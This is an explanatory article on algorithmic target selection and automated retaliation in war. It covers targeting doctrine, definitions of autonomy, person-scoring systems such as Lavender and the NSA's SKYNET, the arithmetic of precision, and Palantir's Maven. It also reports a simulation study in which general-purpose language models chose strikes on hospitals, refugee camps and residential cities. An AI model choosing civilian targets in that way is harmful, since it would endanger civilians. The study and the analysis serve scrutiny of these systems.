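# Algorithmic target selection and automated retaliation in armed conflict

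## What counts as algorithmic target selection, and what counts as automated retaliation?

Algorithmic target selection is the use of software to find, score, rank or remove entries on a list of people or objects that an armed force may attack. Automated retaliation is a counterstrike that software starts, or that it recommends under such time pressure that a person can do little but accept. Both predate the present wave of artificial intelligence. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a survey of military software by Wood, Robbins and colleagues, notes that computer aids for military decisions date from the 1970s and that weapons that pick out targets within preset limits are decades old. The early aids followed rules that experts wrote by hand. Newer ones learn patterns from large stores of images, phone records, intercepted speech and social-media posts, so there may be no written rule that explains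 why the software marked one building and not another.

Both practices are part of targeting, the procedure by which armed forces choose what to attack, in what order and with what. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the American version as a cycle of six phases that runs from the commander's aims to an assessment of the damage. The Joint Chiefs have since updated the publication, and the U.S. Air Force has added changes from it to its own targeting manual, according to the *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

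### One target, from detection to assessment

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by the civilian-harm monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, is a convenient example. It depicts a fictional attack using tools that Airwars says are in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Because Airwars wrote the story to expose weaknesses, it is a better guide to where software is used in the process than to how often it fails.

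Suppose two neighbouring countries are at war. One side's software scans satellite images of a town for changes and flags twelve places in a month. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The software has so far detected only a departure from the usual pattern, which a removals firm could also have caused.

Identification requires other tools. The military draws an electronic boundary around the centre and tracks every phone that crosses it. One phone sends a text, a program translates it, and the words "launching soon" trigger an emergency procedure. The analyst on shift cannot read the dialect, and the duty translator is away. Telecoms records tie the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring program uses his contacts, posts and movements to rate his likelihood of belonging to the enemy at seven out of ten, which is the cut-off. The analyst has three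 minutes to look at the evidence, and confirms the rating. American doctrine calls for "positive identification" before an attack. Its examples of how to get it are visual recognition, electronic signals, friend-or-foe systems and other physical techniques, and do not include a score based on a person's contacts.

Under the American procedure, the building would next have to be nominated as a target. An analyst opens an electronic folder on it, with a unique identifying code, and adds information until the building qualifies for a list of candidates. A board then validates it and moves it to the joint target list, or to a restricted list if conditions attach to striking it. From those two lists, commands nominate the targets they want hit in a given period. Software can search the databases for candidates, fill the folders and model how the loss of one site would affect others.

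Legal review also takes place during validation. Staff check the target against the commander's aims, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire), and lawyers advise throughout. Software can check a proposed target in moments against a separate no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and embassies, provided that the list is current. However, Germany noted in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), that a place may be listed for policy reasons alone, so an attack on a listed place does not always break the law.

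Trained staff then estimate the likely harm to civilians. Computer programs help by calculating what a given weapon would do to a target of a given size and hardness, and which weapon would achieve the intended effect with the least force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow the decision to strike to rest solely on a "mechanistic or numeric process". Cases that exceed a command's limits for sensitive targets go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

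The commander accepts, rejects or amends a draft list of targets ranked by priority. The list may hold more targets than the force can reach, so the ranking can affect which ones are attacked. Once the commander has signed the list, it goes electronically to the units that will carry out the strikes. They plan each strike and are supposed to check again that the target is at the location recorded in its folder and is still worth hitting. Software may guide the weapon in the last seconds before impact.

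Assessment is the last step in the cycle. Analysts judge the damage and recommend a second strike if the first one failed. Their machine-readable reports update the same databases that the next round of targets will come from. This saves time, but a wrong label on the community centre can remain in the databases after the building is destroyed, unless somebody corrects it.

The Joint Chiefs call all this automation "decision support technology" and want commanders to automate steps of the cycle where possible, but they warn about relying on it for expertise. For example, weather data that passes from machine to machine may reach someone who does not know its weaknesses or whether a forecaster has looked at it, and who then accepts a risk based on expired information. Someone who receives a risk score can likewise act on it without knowing its weaknesses or whether it is out of date.

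### Planned strikes and targets that appear

Most of the checks above require time, which staff have in what American doctrine calls deliberate targeting. They know of the target in advance, prepare the folder, and either schedule the strike or keep it ready to be ordered. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up, or become reachable, during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. Some are already on a list but were not selected for that day. Others are unexpected and have no folder.

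Dynamic targeting compresses the targeting process into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" means establishing the target's location and identity, and the "target" step includes the legal check, the estimate of civilian harm and the decision whether to engage. The same general standards apply as for a planned strike, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less about the target. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the steps alone, with a much shorter approval process. For a few time-sensitive targets, such as an enemy leader who has just been located, the commander may also accept a higher risk in advance.

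The community centre shows how a target can move from one track to the other. It is listed and kept under observation for a month. Then the analyst decides that the threat is imminent, command quickly signs off, and a surveillance drone arrives overhead. The drone's software labels the objects four people are loading as crates, and labels the people as military-aged males based on their size and gait. The analyst urges a strike before the trucks leave. There are now only minutes to find any mistakes the earlier software made.

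Even in planned targeting, intelligence agencies don't have to vet every target. They can check a proposed target for signs that somebody has misread what it is, but American doctrine makes this optional because doing it for every target would strain the agencies. Software that nominates targets faster doesn't help the agencies vet more of them, so unless the agencies grow, a smaller share of targets will be vetted.

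### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system gives people information, rankings or recommendations but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The two best-known decision-support systems are Israeli. A survey by Wood and colleagues, drawing on press interviews with Israeli intelligence personnel, reports that Lavender scores people and the Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Israel says that a person must always approve a strike, and has likened its software to a glorified spreadsheet. The survey's examples of autonomous weapons include Harpy, an Israeli munition that homes in on radars, and the American LRASM, an anti-ship missile that can pick its target from a group of vessels.

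The American definitions depend on who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A weapon can find, track and prioritise targets, and even time the shot, and still count as only "semi-autonomous" if an operator chose the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks is specific enough to qualify as a group, but a model of tank is not.

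Some weapons change category in flight. Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. The drone is carrying out a human choice if the pilot had already picked the target, but it becomes an autonomous weapon for the last part of its flight if the software picks one after the link is lost. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the American definitions need an update, at a time when there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

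Wood and colleagues think that decision-support software can be a graver worry than autonomous weapons. In their view, software that recommends targets may let people hand over the moral burden of deciding who dies, whereas weapons with narrow autonomy mostly raise questions of reliability and predictability. They have a point, since an officer who sends a radar-hunting munition into a chosen area has decided a good deal, while an analyst who takes three minutes to accept a score of seven may have decided very little. But the argument holds only while the weapon's task stays narrow, and they also expect pressure to cut human input as the pace of combat rises.

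People are usually said to be in the loop when they must authorise each attack, on the loop when an attack can start without their approval but they can stop it, and out of the loop when their approval isn't needed and they can't stop it. Israel says the Gospel keeps a person in the loop. The crew of a missile-defence battery is on the loop if the battery fires at a salvo by itself while they watch and can halt it. Harpy is the standard example of a weapon that leaves people out of the loop after launch.

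American policy does not use these terms consistently. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* attributes a definition of "in the loop" to the Department of Defense in 2012. But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis written before the 2023 revision, says that the phrase never appears in the department's policy. It adds that the policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but it defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes. Many critics would prefer meaningful human control, a contested standard under which people must have enough information, time and power over an attack for it to be their decision.

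### What an automated response can mean

When the other side has launched a missile that is still in flight, "automated response" can mean any of four things, which carry very different risks.

Automated interception destroys an incoming weapon, such as a missile, without attacking whoever launched it. The American directive has looser rules for interception than for most new autonomous weapons, which need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts a supervised system from this review if the system defends a staffed base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack and selects only equipment, not people, as targets.

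The defender can also fire back at the launcher. This is an attack on a new target, with a crew and perhaps people living nearby, so it raises all the questions that the community centre raised. Launchers move, so the location is soon out of date. Read literally, the directive's exemption for weapons that intercept attacks does not cover firing back. The technical step is small, though, because the radar track used to predict where to intercept the missile can also be projected backward to estimate where it came from.

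Retaliation against the state responsible may target a headquarters or a port hundreds of kilometres from the launch site, and political leaders normally make the decision. Software can warn that an attack has begun, help judge who is behind it, or suggest ways to respond. The law of self-defence and reprisals limits when a state may strike back. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all endorsed human control in one wording or another, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, but the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions of how AI may be used in nuclear operations.

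Finally, the defender can disable the attacker's network with code instead of explosives. The Department of Defense excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities from its directive, so the senior review does not apply to them. According to American targeting doctrine, effects can spread beyond the target through links that several systems share. A network that carries launch orders may also carry a hospital's calls.

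Automated retaliation goes beyond intercepting an attack. It includes firing at the launcher, striking the attacking state or disabling the attacker's network, when software starts the action or leaves people no real time to refuse it.

### The three targeting rules

Three rules of the law of war govern which targets an attacker may choose and how much harm to civilians it may accept. They apply whether a person or a program proposed the target.

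The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military targets. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A community centre becomes a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage, but it may stop being one if the enemy abandons it. The United States interprets "contribution" broadly to include objects that sustain a war effort, so its software might search for more kinds of objects.

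Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule sets no fixed ratio of harm to advantage, and whether the attacker complied depends on what was foreseeable before the strike.

Precautions are the practical steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. Attackers must verify the target and, unless the attack depends on surprise, warn of a bombardment where civilians are present. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack, even after it has begun.

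A program that labels people and buildings can help with distinction only to the extent that its labels are correct, and the duty to cancel an attack has little effect if nobody has the time or means to do so. The most important questions about any of these systems are therefore how reliable the selection is and whether people can still stop or change the decision.

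## How does software turn surveillance data into targets?

Militaries mainly use four kinds of software to turn surveillance data into targets. Object detectors find vehicles and buildings in images. Scoring programs rate people based on their phone records, contacts and movements. Ranking programs put targets in order and match them to available weapons. Language models summarise intelligence and propose what to do next. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the American armed forces, combines most of these functions in one interface, and enough is public about it to show how they work together.

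### Detecting objects in images

An object detector learns from labelled pictures. People draw boxes around thousands of trucks, launchers and aircraft in old images and label each one. A convolutional neural network, which passes small filters across an image to pick up edges and then larger shapes, adjusts its settings until its boxes and labels closely match theirs. Given a new image, it draws boxes and gives each a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Users see only the boxes that score above a cut-off.

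Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, began in 2017 with the review of drone video. Analysts were then spending sixteen-hour days watching the video for small anomalies, according to testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Drones recorded far more than anybody could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in 2022 an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite imaging company, said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. Maven's detectors place a yellow box around each possible target in live satellite or drone video, and analysts remain responsible for checking the labels.

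Vehicles suit this method because tanks of the same model look much alike, armies have plenty of pictures of them, and an analyst can usually check the label by looking at the image. Engineers can therefore count the mistakes and use them to train a better version. Detectors still perform poorly in unfamiliar lighting or surroundings, as Airwars points out, and an enemy can cause more errors with camouflage and decoys.

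Other programs look for changes instead of known objects. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses images of an area and then rebuilds them. After training on images from ordinary days, it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and unusual ones badly, so a large error suggests that something has changed. The change may be innocent. Object detectors have a similar limit because they may correctly identify a truck without showing who owns it or why it is travelling.

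### Scoring people

Fighters who wear no uniform look like civilians from the air, so software has to identify them by their behavior. Its input is in effect a large table with one row for each person or phone. The columns, called features, might hold the number of calls a day, the places visited, or the share of contacts who are known fighters. The program finds combinations of values that are typical of known fighters and scores every other row by how closely it matches those combinations.

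Software usually assesses a person's contacts through link analysis, which draws a network with people as points and their calls or messages as lines. Someone who often speaks to several known fighters scores higher than someone who speaks to none. But a fighter's brother, doctor or landlord may speak to him as often as his comrades do.

In a February 2023 talk, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a program "for finding new terrorists" that Israel first used in Gaza in 2021 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. In a reply reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli military said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

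The tool in the talk used positive-unlabelled learning, a method for cases where all the labelled examples are of one kind. Engineers can train a truck detector on pictures with trucks and pictures without them. An army looking for fighters has a short list of people it believes are fighters, but no list of confirmed civilians. The rest of the population is unlabelled and consists mostly of civilians, along with an unknown number of fighters the army hasn't found.

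A little probability shows what the method can and cannot deliver. Take a person with a given set of features, x. The chance that this person is already on the army's list is

P(listed | x) = P(fighter | x) × P(listed | fighter, x)

If the army's list contains no civilians, the probability that a person is on it equals the probability that the person is a fighter, multiplied by the probability that the army has identified them if they are. The program can estimate the probability of being listed from its data, and uses this as the person's score. If the listed fighters are a random sample of all fighters, every fighter is equally likely to be listed, so the scores will rank people in the right order. To convert a score into the probability that someone is a fighter, somebody has to divide it by the share of all fighters that the army has already listed, which requires knowing how many fighters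 there are. If the army has listed a fifth of them, a score of 0.1 corresponds to a 50% chance of being a fighter. If it has listed half, the same score corresponds to 20%.

The assumption that known fighters are a random sample of all fighters is also hard to defend. An army tends to know about the fighters its surveillance catches, such as those who use phones carelessly or have a relative on file. A program trained on these cases partly learns to find people who resemble the kind of fighter that intelligence services notice. It may therefore give a civilian from a closely watched family a higher score than a careful fighter.

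The list used to train the software may also contain mistakes. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups", and warns that similarly broad definitions in the training data would make civilians more likely to become targets. The software would still be working correctly in that case, since it would be finding more people like those on the list.

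The results are also hard to check. If a stranger scores high, the data cannot show whether the program has found a hidden fighter or made a mistake. Measuring the error rate would require investigating a random sample of high scorers by other means, and the measured rate would be only as reliable as that investigation. This is the main reason scoring people is harder than detecting vehicles, where a second look at the picture often shows whether the program was right.

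The score is also attached to a phone or an account, so a strike based on it can hit someone other than the intended target. Relatives share handsets, and people sell or lend them. Human Rights Watch considers phone location data too inaccurate to establish that a particular person is in a particular place, whether the data comes from cell towers or the phone's satellite positioning.

Finally, a program that worked reasonably well before a war may get much worse once the war begins, because people change how they behave. In a 2021 book on military uses of AI, Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, gave examples of what might raise suspicion, including being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Frequent phone changes may well be useful evidence in quiet times, but under bombardment civilians flee their homes, lose their phones and borrow SIM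 cards, so the program starts to flag displaced families. Fighters who guess which behaviors raise suspicion can also stop doing them. An army without verified examples of civilians may be slow to discover that the program has become less accurate.

### Why a longer list can be a worse one

Suppose, using invented figures, that a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. The base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the cases examined, is 2%. A false positive is a non-fighter whom the software marks, and the false-positive rate is the share of all non-fighters it marks. Recall is the share of all fighters it marks. Precision is the share of marked people who are fighters.

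The program scores everyone, and an officer chooses the threshold above which a person goes on the list. The table compares two thresholds.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Fighters marked | 18,000 | 19,000 |
| Others marked | 9,800 | 29,400 |
| Length of the list | 27,800 | 48,400 |
| Precision | 65% | 39% |

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds small, but it applies to 980,000 people, and so more than a third of the names on the shorter list are wrong. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b, the general formula is

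precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Lowering the threshold adds 20,600 names, of which only 1,000 are fighters, so about 95% of the additions are mistakes. An officer who looks only at how many fighters the software finds will see an improvement from 18,000 to 19,000. With the same number of reviewers, each name will also get a little over half as much review time as before, even though more names need to be removed.

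A low threshold can be reasonable if it only leads an analyst to look more closely at someone, but it is much harder to justify if the list goes to the people who plan strikes. Human Rights Watch understands from press reports that Israeli officers set the threshold for Lavender. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, argues in a yearbook article on Israel's use of AI in Gaza that the threshold for identifying a target affects how discriminating a whole campaign is.

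Precision also depends on the base rate, which the software doesn't control. If the territory had 2,000 fighters instead of 20,000, the higher threshold would mark 1,800 of them along with 9,980 other people, and precision would fall from 65% to 15%. As fighters die or leave during a war, a growing share of the list can be wrong even if the program and its settings stay the same.

A claim that a program is "90% accurate" means little unless we know what the 90% is a share of. If it is precision, the share of listed people who are fighters, a list of 20,000 names contains 2,000 mistakes. If it is recall, the share of fighters who are listed, the list could contain almost any number of civilians. It could also be the share of all adults whom the program classifies correctly. In a population of 20,000 fighters and 980,000 other adults, a program that classified 90% of each group correctly would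 mark 18,000 fighters and 98,000 other people, for a precision of less than 16%. A program that marked nobody would be 98% accurate by the same measure, because 98% of the adults are not fighters.

Accounts of Lavender's reported error rate have the same ambiguity. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* calls it a "10% false positive rate", which strictly would mean that 10% of all the civilians examined were wrongly listed, not that 10% of the people on the list were there by mistake.

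### The NSA's search for couriers

In June 2012, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, presented slides on an attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers using phone records. The news site The Intercept later published the slides, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), which are unusual because they include test results for a program of this kind.

The analysts had the phone records of seven known couriers and wanted to find phones with similar records among about 55 million that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They calculated 80 features from the records, including how often a phone moved between cell towers, because couriers travelled more than most people. They did not listen to calls or trace chains of contacts from the known couriers.

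To test the program, they trained it on six of the seven couriers and checked how high the seventh scored against 100,000 random phones. They repeated the test, leaving out each courier in turn. They had no verified civilians, so they assumed that the random phones belonged to non-targets. That assumption is fairly safe because couriers are so rare, though a few of the apparent false alarms could have been couriers nobody had found.

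The analysts first used a simple method that compared each phone with the average courier. At the setting where it found half of the couriers, it also falsely flagged 20% of the random phones. When they tried a random forest, which trains many decision trees on different parts of the data and combines their predictions, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.18%. They then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008%.

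At these rates, a program scanning 55 million phones would wrongly mark 99,000 (0.18%) or 4,400 (0.008%). If Pakistan had 500 couriers (again an invented figure), a program that found half of them at the lower rate would mark 250 couriers' phones and about 4,400 others. Its precision would be roughly 5%.

The recall figure is also weak because it rests on only seven couriers, so finding one more or one fewer changes it by 14 percentage points. The extra training examples are a problem too, because the analysts kept only the numbers with "interesting" travel patterns and so selected partly for the behaviour that the program was supposed to discover. False alarms fell, but another measure, based on how near the top of the ranking the couriers came, got somewhat worse.

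The analysts then ran the program on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already under NSA surveillance. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one, and the analysts took the result as a sign that they were "on the right track". It is decent evidence that the scores were better than random, but it does not show that the users of those 21 phones were couriers, and it provides no information about the other 479. One of the top scorers worked for the broadcaster Al Jazeera. The slides also label him a member of al-Qaeda, without giving the evidence. Whether or not he was a member, a reporter who covers armed groups may travel much as a courier does.

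Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's approach "ridiculously optimistic" because of how the agency trained the program, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. But he told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm in general. The claim in Privacy International's title goes well beyond the slides, which describe a search for phones worth watching and do not mention strikes. SC Magazine concluded that the algorithm was "probably not" killing thousands of innocent people. The slides do show how a program can have a low error rate and still produce a list that is mostly wrong.

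### Ranking targets and matching them to weapons

Once a force has a list of targets, it has to decide what to attack first and with what. Ranking software usually first removes options that cannot work, such as an aircraft without enough fuel to reach the target. It then scores the remaining pairs of target and weapon. When there are many targets and few aircraft, this becomes what mathematicians call an assignment problem, in which a program searches for the set of pairings with the best total score.

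Computers are good at ranking targets and matching them with aircraft, and the arithmetic is easy to check, but choosing what to score takes judgement. A program that gives most weight to speed may rank a truck that is about to leave above a weapons depot, while one that gives most weight to civilian safety may rank the depot first. Earlier mistakes also carry through, so if a house is on the list because of a wrong phone number, the software will still rank it and choose the most suitable aircraft to bomb it.

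CSIS describes how Maven handles this step in the Pentagon's public demonstrations. A user selects a target that a detector has found, and the system shows which aircraft or other weapons are nearby. An algorithm can propose and rank them, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same interface. Maven also displays where civilians are, but CSIS does not list expected civilian harm among the criteria for comparing weapons.

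### How Maven joins the parts

Stanley told Congress that good detectors had not been enough because analysts were still copying results into PowerPoint slides and "swiveling between eight disconnected screens". Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

The Maven Smart System gathers the data. U.S. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and the number has since grown significantly. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, which Maven shows on a single map. Stanley said in May 2026 that his teams had added new sources of intercepted signals for the war with Iran. By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything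 app* (Croxton, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official as saying that it then had more than 100,000 users, about twice as many as in January.

Palantir's documents on Maven list six basic capabilities: managing the picture of the battlefield, managing targets, planning and carrying out operations, detecting objects, sharing intelligence with allies, and generative AI. The list does not include a score for how likely a person is to be a fighter. Maven is therefore a good example of how software combines detection, ranking and language models, but published material on it reveals little about scoring people.

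Linking the systems removes a lot of tedious work, but it also removes some of the chances that a person copying a detection from one system to another might notice something odd. Errors can also accumulate. If a target's identity, location and military use are each correct 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three will be correct only 73% of the time. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour because people still check the labels. But its evidence is mostly about speed, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians.

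### Language models

A language model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and its developers then train it to follow instructions. It can summarise a report, translate a message or answer questions about a set of documents. Officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). No staff could read that much, so people must rely on software for most of it.

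CSIS describes several language-model tools in Maven. One analyses documents that a user uploads, another provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and a third lets people without programming skills build new functions. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that language models can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop courses of action, the alternative plans that staff put to a commander. In a demonstration that Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asked an assistant about a hypothetical battlefield, received several plans, and moved one forward from the same window.

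Anthropic's Claude has powered these functions. After a contract dispute with the company, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October 2026, according to DefenseScoop.

Mistakes by language models are harder to spot than mistakes by detectors. An analyst who doubts a yellow box can look at what is inside it. A false summary may be as fluent as a true one, and checking it means reading the source documents, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Airwars warns that language models invent content and miss the nuances of dialect. The models can also drop a "possibly" from the original report, and the next reader will then mistake a guess for a fact.

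Plans are even harder to check because there is often no correct answer to compare them with. Researchers can at least put a model in a simulated war and record which targets it chooses.

### A test of language models' choice of targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, simulated air conflicts using three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, a single model controlled all six unnamed countries. On each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a menu of 30, and the next prompt included a summary of what all the countries had done. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and kept everything else the same.

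Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes. Five were on military targets, such as an airbase. Five were on dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both civilian and military purposes. The other five were on civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

Drinkall used four measures. Two count the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets in each simulation, and the other two estimate the harm, as an average and as the worst single strike. To estimate harm, he gave each of these target types a casualty figure, the mean of three recent real attacks. The figures range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

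| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

All three models chose civilian targets in some simulations. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The differences between models in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. Region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes, but two of the models chose more dual-use targets in some regions than in others.

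The strikes also became more harmful as the simulations went on. The average casualty figure for a civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, and all three models showed the same trend. Drinkall did not establish why, but the models may have been continuing a pattern, since each prompt contained a log of earlier actions. A test of a single decision would miss the increase.

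Each simulation involved 252 choices (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns), so even LLaMA-3.1 picked a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. That is still a bad result, because the menu labeled targets clearly enough that no model could have mistaken a civilian target for a military one. Dual-use strikes were far more common. Many such attacks are lawful, depending on how the enemy uses the site and how many civilians are at risk, but the simulation didn't include those details. It also assigned no casualty figure to strikes on military targets, although these can kill civilians too.

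Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and that the results do not predict how a model adapted for military use would behave. He did not test Claude, and newer models have since overtaken the three he tested. The more recent *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945 and found severe gaps in their abilities. It identifies incomplete information and compression as two influences on a model's reliability. Compression lets a model run on small hardware, which matters for units that need to use one in the field, away from a large data centre.

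Drinkall also did not put human officers through the same 14 turns, so his study cannot show whether they would have chosen fewer civilian targets than the models did.

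## What is known about Israel's use of Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza?

Israeli intelligence officers have described three programs that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to target, Lavender scores people, and "Where's Daddy?" reports when a man marked as a target has entered his home. The IDF confirms that it uses the Gospel and Lavender but denies that either selects targets.

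Most of the detail comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language sister, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. The magazine names none of these sources.

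### The Gospel

The IDF (2024), in an article last updated in October 2026, says the Gospel merges data from separate databases and points an analyst to objects that may be linked to an armed group. The IDF says the analyst examines the basis for the suggestion, adds any other relevant intelligence and decides whether the object is a military target. Under the procedure it describes, an authorised intelligence officer must approve that decision, and an operational commander later decides whether to strike.

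The officers described a similar process with much less scrutiny. One said someone reviews each target before an attack but doesn't have to spend long on it. Another had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, which the IDF created in 2019 to use AI to produce targets faster. He said staff worked through a checklist and felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

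The Gospel's suggestions included the homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. Each target file included an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill, and a general directive set the maximum number allowed. Under "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could strike any target whose file showed five or fewer expected civilian deaths.

A review of the 2021 Gaza war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, found that the Gospel had little data from which to learn what a harmless building looks like. This was because the army had kept examples of targets but discarded intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. The institute's vice president hoped that the army had since corrected this.

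The best-known figure for the speed of target production comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff. He told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army had produced 50 targets a year in Gaza in some past years, whereas its AI-assisted "machine" produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. The comparison overstates the software's effect because it sets quiet years against days of war, when fighting exposes new sites and more people are looking for them. Israel was already striking more than 100 targets a day in 2014, when it hit between 5,266 and 6,231 in 51 days.

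The target list lasted longer in 2023 than in earlier wars. Officers said the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In the new war, the IDF reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 430 a day. By mid-December it had struck more than 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

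### Lavender

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill a man at home first had to "incriminate" him. This meant cross-checking the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then finding out where he lived and when he was home. The list of such targets held a few dozen names. After 7 October, the officers said, the army decided that any member of the military wing could be targeted at home, whatever his rank. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that Israel did not know who the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them.

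Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and used the kind of scoring described in the previous section to rate almost everyone there from 1 to 100. At its peak, the list of people who scored above the threshold had 37,000 names.

B. said the number changed constantly because it depended on where officers set the threshold. On days when they ran short of targets, they lowered it, and police officers and civil defence workers began to appear. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers.

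About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the list. Officers say that from then on they were to treat the listing of a junior militant much like an order, without having to look at the intelligence behind it. The only remaining check on the target's identity was whether he was male, since Hamas's military wing has no women. B. checked this by listening to a voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day.

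At 20 seconds each, an officer can check 60 names in 20 minutes. A shortage of time therefore does not by itself explain such brief checks, although B. may have had other work and an assessment of civilian harm still had to follow. By his account, the army had also concluded that longer checks were unnecessary.

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or somebody else. Listening for a man's voice cannot detect the mistake if another man has the phone.

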